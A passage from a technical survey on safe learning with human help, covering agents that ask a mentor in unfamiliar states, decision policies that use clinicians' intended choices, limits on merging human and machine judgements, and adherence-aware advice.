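so a limit on the left side is also a limit on the right. An action that the driver never takes has probability zero under the imitator, and any finite limit forbids it.

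To keep the truth in the set with probability 1 − δ, the designer must set α below δ times the truth's prior weight and retain every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the truth's prior weight is one in a thousand and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005, so the set can be large and the imitator very cautious. An earlier theorem shows that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite. The probability could therefore fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

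Nobody has tested the remedy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it well. An ensemble of models is the obvious substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Their method also gives up some performance, because it rules out strategies that no person would use, including good ones.

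### Why ordinary regret guarantees fail

The pessimistic imitator needs a mentor it can ask for help. More generally, a learner that works alone cannot be both safe and successful in a world with irreversible errors.

Kosoy (2019) gives a two-state example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. In the first state, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it. Action *b* leads to the second state, a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. In another possible world, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot safely find out, and whatever it does, its regret grows linearly with time in at least one of the two worlds.

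Most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent can recover from any state, and others assume that it restarts after each episode. A third group compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, a car incurs no regret after it has driven into a river, because no policy could do better from there.

Even that lenient standard can be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act optimally from wherever they are, in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because if it stopped trying something, there would be another environment, identical so far, where one more try would bring the highest reward for ever. One of those tries will destroy the agent unless destruction becomes inaccessible,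 which for an advanced agent would mean a great loss of capability. The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-perfect reward for ever.

An average regret that goes to zero isn't enough either, because the total risk of catastrophe has to be small. If the risk averages 0.1% per step over 10,000 steps, the chance of surviving all of them is about 0.005%.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

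Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore make survival the objective. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action a in state s, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product

μ_1(s_1, a_1) × μ_2(s_2, a_2) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

Regret is the mentor's product of probabilities minus the agent's, both computed for the same sequence of states. The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it the right action for the current state.

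The agent must be able to apply an answer to more than one state. The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s changes the chance of survival by at most

L × (distance between s and s′).

Suppose a mentor reads X-rays, and the state is the size of a spot in millimetres. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, reusing the mentor's answer for a 2 mm spot when the spot is 2.3 mm adds at most 0.6 percentage points of risk.

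This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the possible states divide into 10,000 sections, and the mentor's action in one section gives no information about the others. With 1,000 questions, the agent learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess may reduce its chance of survival by only 0.0025% on average, but over a million steps it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of survival falls to about 0.001%, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible.

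The mentor's policy must therefore come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Rules of the form "recommend a biopsy above some size" make up such a class, because each of the mentor's answers narrows down the cut-off. The formal condition limits how many states the class can label in every possible way. Some versions also require that the states not be too concentrated in places that an adversary picks.

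The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a candidate policy from the class, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor, and see what action it proposes.
2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor anyway and update the candidates.
3. Among the states where unfamiliarity led the agent to ask, find the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and follow the answer.
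4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Suppose the mentor has recommended waiting on a 2 mm spot and doing a biopsy on a 6 mm spot, and the permitted distance is 0.5 mm. If the candidate proposes waiting on a 2.3 mm spot, the agent acts. If it proposes waiting on a 5.8 mm spot, the agent asks the mentor. The 6 mm case is close enough, but the mentor recommended a biopsy there, and the nearest case of waiting is 3.8 mm away.

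Step 1 keeps mistakes rare, and step 3 limits the risk each one adds. With one-dimensional states and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, which add at most 0.0001 each to the risk, or 0.01 in total. It asks about 100,000 questions. For a run 100 times as long, the designer sets a shorter permitted distance. The agent then makes more mistakes, about 460, but the total added risk falls to 0.002, and the share of steps on which it asks a question falls from 10% to 4.6%.

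### From survival to reward

Most tasks involve more than avoiding catastrophe. That model also compares the agent with the mentor only on the states the agent reaches. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Markov decision processes, where actions determine later states. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the agent enters a trap on the first step while the mentor goes on to earn 1 per step over T steps, the agent's regret is almost T.

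They split this regret in two by considering what the mentor would earn in the states the agent reaches. The first part is how much worse those states are than the mentor's own, and the second is how much worse the agent's actions in them are than the mentor's would be. Bounding the first part now requires local generalization to hold for the transition probabilities, so that an action borrowed from a similar state leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's action would. A small probability δ of ending up somewhere different can reduce expected later reward by at most δT, even if the difference is permanent.

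The regret in reward is therefore at most about T times the added risk from the survival problem. If that risk goes to zero as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T. The algorithm stays essentially the same and asks in unfamiliar states. For states with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to constants and logarithms. Earlier results of this kind needed a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. This one covers infinitely many states, with no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment.

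The cost is the dependence on n. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and an agent that stays in a small part of its state space may ask far less often. But a camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem gives no useful limit unless the state has a much more compact description. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting from existing records so the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space.

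The agent also observes no rewards, so it has no means of discovering that something works better than what the mentor does.

### Other rules for when to ask

**Mentee**, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose, can outperform its mentor. It keeps probabilities over possible environments and mentor policies, and maximises expected reward when it acts alone. It is more likely to ask the mentor for help when it expects to learn more from the answer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the probability of asking goes to zero. For example, if it starts with 100 bits of uncertainty, it can't expect to gain a bit of information from each of 1,000 questions. In the limit, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's.

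Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which, on average, a fifth of the cells were traps that imposed a penalty of 30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor or any of the three agents that explored by themselves, and it asked for help on 6.7% of steps. Its guarantee is weaker than this result, because it compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current state. Mentee is also safe only when it asks, and can still enter a trap while acting alone if it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

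Kosoy closes that gap with a stronger assumption about the mentor, called the advisor. In every state, the advisor takes only actions that avoid traps, and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It samples one and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, since it is safe under all of them. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the advisor.

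The agent's regret is measured against the best possible policy, even if the advisor finds the best action only one time in twenty. For an expected length of 10,000 steps, regret is on the order of 1,000 and the number of delegations is on the order of 10, ignoring constant factors. But the regret bound includes the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for a list of 100, so the expected length must exceed a trillion steps before the bound limits regret at all. The agent must also drop unlikely hypotheses to make progress, and it has a small chance of dropping the true one.

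The newest of these methods, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), makes the agent wary of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted average reward falls to −1. With L = 99 and normal rewards close to 1, this happens when the agent expects a reward of −99 for about 2% of its discounted future.

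They prove that the agent's own optimisation never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it. In the theorem about imitators, events of this kind allowed the policy to depart from human behaviour, but here they lead the agent to hand over to a mentor. The guarantee does not cover harms that take a long description, and the agent is as uncomputable as the idealised imitator.

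The agent also hands over control to its mentors at random times to learn from them. Ignoring constant factors, it comes close to the best mentor or exceeds it on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The random handovers become rarer only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule in the theorem, each step still has a 1% chance of starting a handover after a million steps, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. A mentor is then in control about 70% of the time, so much of the agent's good performance comes from the mentors.

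| Method | When the agent asks | Comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor has not taken the proposed action in any similar state | The mentor, from the start |
| Cohen, Catt and Hutter | It expects to learn a lot | The mentor, from the agent's current state |
| Kosoy | The advisor might never take the proposed action | The best policy, from the start |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Its predicted reward is low, or at random | The best mentor, from the agent's current state |

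### What asking for help requires

In all four models, the environment does not change until the mentor answers. In practice, if a person needs five seconds to take in a traffic scene, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in that time. A system that asks for help therefore needs a fallback that can keep it safe until the answer arrives. It also needs enough people to answer. If each of 1,000 robots asks once an hour and an answer takes a minute, about 17 people have to be answering at any time. Many robots can also meet unfamiliar situations at once, as when snow falls on a whole city, and they then wait longest for answers just when they most need them.

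The mentor must also be good enough to serve as the standard. Suppose a mentor avoids catastrophe with 99.999% probability at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor's chance of survival is about 0.005%, so even a reckless agent has almost no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

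Requiring the mentor to act safely whenever asked is demanding, because the agent asks for help in the least familiar states, where people also have the least experience. But the mentor does not have to recognise dangerous actions, as a supervisor who vetoes them would. A person may never take a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they could not recognise it as dangerous. An agent that wrongly treats a state as familiar will not ask for help, and then only a correction started by the human can stop it.

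The weakest assumption is that the agent can tell when a state is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues require exact distances between states, measured in a way that reflects risk. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, for example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar. The agent doesn't need to know the right description of the state, but its detector must behave as if the agent knew it, and building a perfect detector is an open problem. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar states misses 50 out of 1,000. If acting alone in each of those 50 carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 61%.

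## Using the human's own choice as information

Consulting a person can help even when the machine detects nothing unfamiliar, because people also act on unrecorded facts, such as how frail a patient looks. These facts affect the clinician's decision, so the decision is a clue to them.

### Why a perfect experiment is not enough

Suppose a treatment helps the half of patients who have a certain condition and harms the other half just as much, and the records don't show who has the condition. Even a flawless trial with a million patients will find that treating everyone and treating nobody are equally good. Either way, half the patients get the right decision, and no policy based on the records alone can do better.

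The choices made by clinicians who examine the patients are useful information unless the clinicians judge the condition correctly exactly half the time. If they are right 80% of the time, replacing them with the learned policy would cut the share of right decisions to 50%. If they are right only 20% of the time, doing the opposite of what they intend is right for 80% of patients.

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, study policies that take the intended choice as an input. ("Regime" is the statisticians' word for a policy.) Let x be the recorded facts, a_D the action the clinician intends, and Y(a) the outcome after action a. The best ordinary policy picks the action with the highest E[Y(a) | x]. The *superoptimal* policy picks

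π_C(x, a_D) = the action a with the highest E[Y(a) | x, a_D].

The superoptimal policy is never worse on average than the ordinary policy. Among patients with the same recorded facts, it picks the best action separately for those the clinician would treat and those the clinician would not, whereas the ordinary policy gives both groups the same action. The superoptimal policy also does at least as well on average as the clinicians, because copying their choice, a_D, is one of the rules it can choose.

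If clinicians act only on facts in the records, the split adds no information and the two policies are identical. So a clinician who claims to outperform the best policy based on the records is also claiming that the records omit something relevant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' guarantee holds only when the default is a fixed function of the recorded features, so it doesn't cover clinicians who also use information that wasn't recorded.

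*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the idea to repeated decisions. Its simulated physician reacts to a patient's mood and wealth, which the machine cannot observe, but always picks the worse option. At each visit, the patient's chance of being healthy is 10% to 30% with the physician's choice and 70% to 90% with the opposite one. The physician's average reward was 19, compared with 49 for random choices and 50 for a machine that learned without the physician. A machine that was also given the physician's intended choice averaged 79. Real physicians are unlikely to be so consistently wrong, but the example shows that a person's choices can be very informative even when they are inaccurate.

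Zhang and Bareinboim also limited how often the machine could ask. With advice available 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, it achieved about 11%, 46% and 88% of the full gain. In this example, then, no small set of cases accounted for most of the value of asking.

Conversely, *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) points out that a person can use a machine's recommendation as a clue to data the person hasn't seen.

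### Learning when to follow and when to reverse

For a single decision with two options, a randomised trial and ordinary clinic records are enough to find the superoptimal policy. Among patients with the same recorded facts, the records give the average outcome in the clinic (C), and the trial gives the average outcome if everyone receives the treatment (T) and if nobody does (N).

Treating nobody differs from clinic practice only for the patients whom clinicians would treat. If N is higher than C, those patients would do better without the treatment. Similarly, if T is higher than C, the patients whom clinicians leave untreated would do better with it. The policy is therefore:

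- If the clinician intends to treat, treat when C ≥ N, and otherwise withhold treatment.
- If the clinician intends not to treat, withhold treatment when C ≥ T, and otherwise treat.

The table shows three possible sets of recovery rates.

| Clinic (C) | Treat everyone (T) | Treat nobody (N) | Best policy | Its recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 55% | 50% | Follow the clinician | 62% |
| 62% | 55% | 65% | Treat nobody | 65% |
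| 62% | 70% | 65% | Do the opposite | 73% |

The last figure is T + N − C, because each patient receives whichever option the clinic would not have given.

The trial doesn't have to record what clinicians intended, but the two samples must come from the same population, and clinicians must sometimes choose each option for patients with the same recorded facts. With three or more treatments, the averages are not enough to determine the answer, so researchers have to ask for the clinician's choice before they randomise. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call this strategy counterfactual randomisation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

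The guarantee applies to the true averages, and Stensrud and colleagues warn that a policy estimated from limited data can do worse than the clinicians. In the second row of the table, C and N differ by three points. Distinguishing that difference from chance at 95% confidence requires about 2,000 patients in each sample, all with the same recorded facts. A hospital that wants protection against estimation error therefore still needs the kind of test used for policies learned from logs.

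Without a trial, analysts need another source of chance variation in treatment. Stensrud and colleagues used bed occupancy to study 13,011 patients whom British hospitals assessed for intensive care. A full unit makes prompt admission less likely, and they assume that occupancy affects survival only through prompt admission. Estimated seven-day survival was 86% under the doctors' decisions, 93% under the best ordinary policy (95% interval 40% to 100%) and 97% under the superoptimal one (77% to 100%). These intervals are too wide to establish that either policy would save lives.

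Occupancy can also make the doctor's choice more informative. Suppose doctors admit everyone when beds are free, but only severe cases when the unit is nearly full. An admission to a nearly full unit then shows that the doctor judged the case severe, which an admission when beds are free does not.

### Following the clinician until the best moment to hand over

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, and a policy that uses the clinician's intention at every step is hard to learn and run. Once the machine has overruled the clinician, the clinician's next intention concerns a course of treatment they did not choose.

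*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) proposes a simpler class of policies. An *initiation regime* follows the clinician until the first step at which it picks a different action. From then on, the algorithm decides, using the recorded facts and the clinician's choices up to that point. It never returns control, unlike an arbiter that switches repeatedly. The handover time can differ between patients.

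Let h be everything recorded so far, including the clinician's earlier choices, and let R_k be the reward at step k. W_k is the best achievable value from step k onward while the clinician is still in control, and V_k is the best value after the handover. Then

W_k(h, a_D) = max{ E[R_k + W_{k+1} | h, a_D, take a_D], E[R_k + V_{k+1} | h, a_D, take the other action] }.

V follows the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the algorithm picks the best action at each step, except that the equation's expectations also depend on the clinician's choices up to the handover. A computer solves this equation backward from the last step, as with the recursion for switching drivers. If the algorithm agrees with the clinician, there is no handover, and the algorithm can still use the clinician's next choice as information.

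The class includes never handing over and also running the best ordinary algorithm from the start. The best initiation regime is therefore at least as good on average as either:

E[total reward, best initiation regime] ≥ max{ E[total reward, clinician], E[total reward, algorithm] }.

Laurendeau and colleagues show with a two-step example that using the human's choice as information can be strictly better than ignoring it. At each step, a new hidden condition affects half the patients. At step 1, patients with the condition score 16 with treatment and 10 without it, while the others score −4 with treatment and 0 without it. At step 2, the scores for treating and not treating are swapped. At both steps, clinicians treat 90% of patients who have the condition and 10% of those who don't, so they are usually right at step 1 and usually wrong at step 2.

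| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician throughout | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Algorithm throughout, ignoring the clinician | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Clinician at step 1, then the algorithm ignoring the clinician's new choice | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Best initiation regime | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The best initiation regime follows the clinician at step 1 and does the opposite of what the clinician intends at step 2. Overruling the clinician at step 1 would also lower the score at step 2, because the algorithm would no longer have the clinician's new choice to reverse.

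#### What the trial has to look like

When there are several decisions, a conventional trial plus clinic records is no longer enough. Suppose a trial randomly assigns a patient a drug at step 1, and a clinician in ordinary practice chooses the same drug for another patient with an identical record. Unlike the random assignment, the clinician's choice depended on hidden facts, so the trial doesn't show how the second patient would respond to a different treatment at step 2.

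Laurendeau and colleagues propose randomising when each patient enters a trial. At each step, a patient still under the clinician's care either stays there or enters the trial, which randomises all their remaining treatments. With two treatments and K steps, and ignoring recorded facts, this design needs 2^(K+1) − 1 arms instead of the usual 2^K. Two decisions need 7 arms instead of 4, and five need 63 instead of 32. Researchers already run trials inside long-term cohort studies, and these trials come close to this design if the cohort's records include earlier treatments.

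Laurendeau and colleagues' case study concerns chronic lower back pain. A patient first receives either the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care. Three months later, the patient receives either exercise with manual therapy or acceptance and commitment therapy, a psychological treatment. A real trial with 630 patients randomised both decisions but did not record what the doctors would have recommended, so the researchers used simulated data. They estimated each policy from 1,630 simulated patients and tested it on 20,000 more. The table gives results for the staggered-entry design, where higher scores are better.

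| Policy | Original simulation | Doctors misread the hidden factor at the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors throughout | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Algorithm throughout | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Best initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.05 on either side, so the differences between the initiation regime and the other policies are not due to chance in the test. But the estimation models had the correct form, which an analyst working with real patient data can't count on. The case study is a check that the method works when its assumptions hold, and it provides no evidence about treating back pain.

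Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial in which a computer set doses of blood thinners. For 79% of patients in the computer group, doctors chose the doses for the first three weeks, until they had enough history to trust the program. That group's clotting measurements were closer to the target than those of patients whose doctors set every dose. The comparison doesn't establish whether the late handover to the computer helped, because the trial did not randomize when it happened.

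### Why no fixed rule can merge two opinions safely

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a person's judgement and a machine's cannot be safely merged without joint data, even if both are *calibrated*. A source is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answer is yes. For example, the answer should be yes in 60% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 60%.

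The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule is at least as accurate as the less accurate source in every population, it must essentially always follow the same source, except when the other source is certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

A population of 240 patients, built with the method in their proof, shows how merging goes wrong.

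| Patients | Ill? | Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 60% | 30% |
| 30 | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | No | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | No | 0% | 60% |
| 70 | No | 0% | 30% |
| 70 | No | 30% | 0% |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor estimates a 60% chance of illness for 50 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and a 30% chance for another 100, 30 of whom are ill. Working alone, the doctor diagnoses illness when the estimate is above 50%, which produces 20 false alarms and 30 missed cases, or 50 errors in total. The machine alone also makes 50 errors.

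Averaging the estimates gives at most 45% for any patient, so the merged system diagnoses nobody and makes 60 errors. Following whichever source is more confident produces the same 60 errors, because a 30% estimate is a more confident "no" than a 60% estimate is a "yes".

The general proof uses the same idea. If a rule overrules the doctor at some pair of estimates, one can construct a population in which the rule is wrong at exactly that pair and the doctor does better. One can construct a similar population for the machine, and when the two populations are combined, the rule does worse than both the doctor and the machine.

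The theorem applies even when a source is highly confident. If a calibrated source gives a probability of 95%, the 5% of cases in which it is wrong may be exactly those in which the other source disagrees. Only certainty is unaffected by the other source's information. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a safe arrangement in which one source decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. In practice, it is hard to establish that a mistake is obvious, since even a long record without errors doesn't prove certainty.

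The theorem concerns the number of wrong yes-or-no answers. For squared error, averaging the probabilities never gives a larger error than the worse source does. In the example, averaging increases the number of wrong diagnoses but lowers the mean squared error from about 0.14 to 0.10.

### Why the two results agree

The superoptimal policy is at least as good as either source. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when the designer knows only each source's calibration, meaning how that source relates to the truth on its own. The superoptimal policy also requires data on how human choices and outcomes are related among patients with the same recorded facts.

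With such data, a rule can diagnose all 240 patients correctly, because every patient with one estimate of 60% and the other of 30% is ill, and everyone else is healthy. The same rule would do badly in a population where most patients with those two estimates are healthy, so the theorem still holds. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a rule fitted to its own doctors will work with another hospital's doctors, or with new doctors of its own.

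### Whether people keep reporting what they would do

Using the rule can also change the link between choices and outcomes. In clinic records, the clinician's choice determined what happened to the patient. Once a machine decides, the clinician only states a choice. Laurendeau and colleagues note that people then have little incentive to state one or even think about it, especially after the machine has repeatedly contradicted them.

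If the clinicians in the earlier example, who are right 80% of the time, start answering at random in half the cases, their accuracy falls to 65%. A policy that follows their answers still beats the 50% achieved without them, but it is now worse than leaving the clinicians in charge.

Reversing clinicians' choices is more fragile than following them. If clinicians who were right 20% of the time learn from their mistakes and reach 80%, a machine that keeps doing the opposite will be right for only 20% of patients. The same happens if they don't improve but start reporting the opposite of what they intend, so that the machine does what they want. Stensrud and colleagues expect behaviour to be more stable where a study has confirmed the clinicians' choices, because they then have no reason to change. For reversals, they suggest asking clinicians what they would have done before they learned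 of the study, though this requires clinicians to reconstruct a judgement they now believe was wrong.

If the human's choices persistently need to be reversed, that is also a reason to find out why. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century physician who investigated why women in prestigious maternity wards died more often. Doctors were coming to the wards from autopsies with unwashed hands. Sending women elsewhere would have helped while that continued, but handwashing removed the reason to send them away.

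Initiation regimes avoid part of the problem, because the clinician's choices are carried out until the handover. A hospital could also carry out the clinician's stated choice in a random 10% of cases. This would give clinicians a reason to answer carefully and let the hospital check whether their accuracy had changed. If reversing the clinician's choice is right for 80% of patients and following it is right for the other 20%, carrying out these random choices would lower the overall share of right decisions by six percentage points. A clinician who knows that the machine usually does the opposite could still misreport on purpose.

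## Advising a person who keeps the final decision

In most decision aids, unlike the policies in the last section, the algorithm recommends an action and the clinician, merchant or driver decides whether to follow it. The default is what that person would usually do.

### When good advice makes things worse

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, apply the adherence θ, the probability of following the advice, at every step:

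π_C(a | s) = θπ_L(a | s) + (1 − θ)π_D(a | s).

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes a drug that is worth 5 to the patient. A newer drug is worth 10 if the doctor adjusts the dose correctly at a second visit, and 0 if not. This doctor would adjust it wrongly out of habit. An algorithm that assumes perfect adherence recommends the new drug and then the right dose, which would be worth 10 if the doctor followed both recommendations.

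With θ = 0.3, the doctor stays with the familiar drug 70% of the time. The other 30% of patients start the new drug, but only 30% of them get the right dose. The average is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.4,

which is less than the 5 that patients would get if the algorithm gave no advice at all. In general the value is 5(1 − θ) + 10θ², and this exceeds 5 only when θ is above 0.5.

The model assumes the doctor decides afresh at each visit. The last column of the table gives the results if a share θ of doctors follow all advice and the rest follow none.

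| θ | Each visit decided separately | Some doctors always follow, others never |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Two hospitals could therefore record the same 30% adherence to the first recommendation, yet the advice would harm patients in one and help them in the other. The difference depends on adherence at the second visit among patients already on the new drug. If it is above 50%, recommending the drug helps patients, however few doctors follow the first recommendation. Teaching doctors to adjust the dose would also work, raising the average to 6.5 with θ still at 0.3.

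This can happen even when the doctor's second step isn't reliably wrong. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a similar example in which the user picks at random at the second step, and the threshold is again one half. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice that assumes perfect adherence does worse than the default by an arbitrarily large margin.

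### Computing the best advice

The remedy is to plan for a person who will also ignore some of the later advice. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a now, when the person will go on following advice with probability θ. The best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [θQ(s, a) + (1 − θ)Q(s, a_D)].

The second term doesn't depend on the advice, so the algorithm recommends the action with the highest Q. In the example, starting the new drug is worth 10θ, since the right dose follows with probability θ. At θ = 0.3 that is 3, less than the familiar drug's 5, so the algorithm recommends the familiar drug.

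This is an ordinary Markov decision process with altered rewards and transition probabilities, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet solve it with standard methods, either by repeating the update above until the values settle or by linear programming. One fixed recommendation per state is enough, with no randomisation. The resulting advice is never worse than the default, because the algorithm can always recommend what the person would do anyway. The value of the advice never falls as θ rises.

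The best advice changes only at a finite number of values of θ, so a rough estimate is often enough. A valid lower bound on θ also works. If θ is between 0.4 and 0.7, the advice computed for 0.4 has the best worst-case result. But this caution can lead to a worse result when θ is above the bound. In the example, it means recommending the familiar drug, which gives 5, when the new drug would give 6.4 if θ were 0.7.

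All this assumes that people are equally willing to change their habits in every state, or that the designer knows how their willingness varies. If a person will change their habits in only a limited number of states, and may pick the least helpful ones, it is NP-hard even to closely approximate the result of given advice.

The loss from ignoring θ depends on what the person does in the states that the advice leads to. In a simulated machine-maintenance problem where the default was never to repair anything, the loss reached 13.34% of the achievable return, and the ordinary optimal advice was right only when θ was at least 0.88. In a simulated treatment problem, the largest loss was 6.52% when the default was always a low dose and close to zero when it was always a high dose.

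When today's choice has no effect on the next case, the best recommendation is the best action, whatever the adherence level θ. Low adherence then reduces the benefit of the advice but can't turn good advice into bad advice.

### Estimating adherence

Counting how often people do what the algorithm recommends overstates θ, because they would sometimes have done it anyway. Suppose the advice agrees with the person's habit in 60% of cases and θ is 0.3. The person's action then matches the advice in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% of cases. An engineer who mistook 72% for θ would recommend the new drug and lower the average from 5 to 4.4. Only cases where the advice differs from the habit provide information about θ, so estimating it requires knowing the habit.

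Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, present an algorithm that learns the values of actions by trial and error. As it learns, it uses an estimate of θ, the probability that the person follows the advice, based on how often they have followed it so far. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best advice if θ is constant and the default is known and always picks the same action in the same state. People who are tired or inconsistent don't always pick the same action, so the proof doesn't cover them.

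*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines θ differently, as the probability that the person takes the recommended action for whatever reason, and allows a separate value for each state and action. Higher adherence never lowers the best achievable value, so the algorithm can be optimistic by planning with an upper bound on each θ. It starts with every bound at 1, as if people followed all advice, and lowers the bounds as people ignore advice.

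In the drug example, this optimism means recommending the new drug until the upper bound on second-visit adherence falls below 0.5. With a true value of 0.3 and a simple 95% bound, that takes about 38 second visits. Only 30% of patients reach a second visit, so the experiment takes about 127 patients, at an average loss of 0.6 each. Planning with a lower bound avoids this loss, but if the bound starts below 0.5, the algorithm never recommends the new drug and so never collects data on whether doctors would follow the advice about the dose. A hospital could avoid both problems by testing second-step adherence in a simulation or on patients already taking the drug.

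Chen and colleagues bound the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best by more than ε. When only θ is unknown, the bound grows like H²S²A/ε², for H steps, S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to a million episodes for 10 steps, 25 states, 4 actions and a shortfall of 0.5 out of a possible 10. Like the earlier regret bounds, this bound is no use for planning a trial.

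Dieckow and Murena instead start with a range of possible users, each with a habit and an acceptance rate, and update the probability of each after every response. On a simulated grid with strongly avoided areas, their method beat ordinary optimal advice when users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, and did about as well as an assistant that knew the user exactly. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated acceptance, and naive counting also errs by overestimating it. They have not yet tested the method on people.

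### Advice that is too hard to check, or too frequent

A constant θ also leaves out the effort of judging a recommendation. A programmer may reject an excellent rewrite of an entire module because checking it would take all day, yet accept a small patch. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the chance of acceptance as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ[gain − ρ·g(d)])),

where d is the size of the proposed change, g(d) is the effort of checking it, ρ is the user's sensitivity to that effort, and κ is how decisively the user responds.

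In one illustration by Zhu and colleagues, κ = 1, a change of size d gains d, and the checking penalty is 0.5d². The user then accepts a change of size 1 with probability 62%, size 2 with 50% and size 4 with 2%. Size 2 gives about the highest expected gain, but the assistant learns most about ρ from the response to a proposal of about size 3, which the user accepts only 18% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is always one the user is more likely to reject than accept. An assistant trained only to get its proposals accepted therefore learns slowly about its user. Their planner makes some proposals to gain information, and in simulations this helped when checking effort was the main obstacle.

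Advice can also tire the person receiving it. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models a patient who gets a daily recommendation from a health app. Each recommendation may lower the patient's engagement, while success may raise it. Lower engagement makes the patient less likely to follow the next day's recommendation, so the best recommendation for today is not always the best one for the month.

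One response is to advise less often. Chen and colleagues penalize the algorithm by β for each recommendation, so it makes one only when following the best advice from that point on would be worth at least β more than leaving the person alone. Users can set β to suit their preferences.

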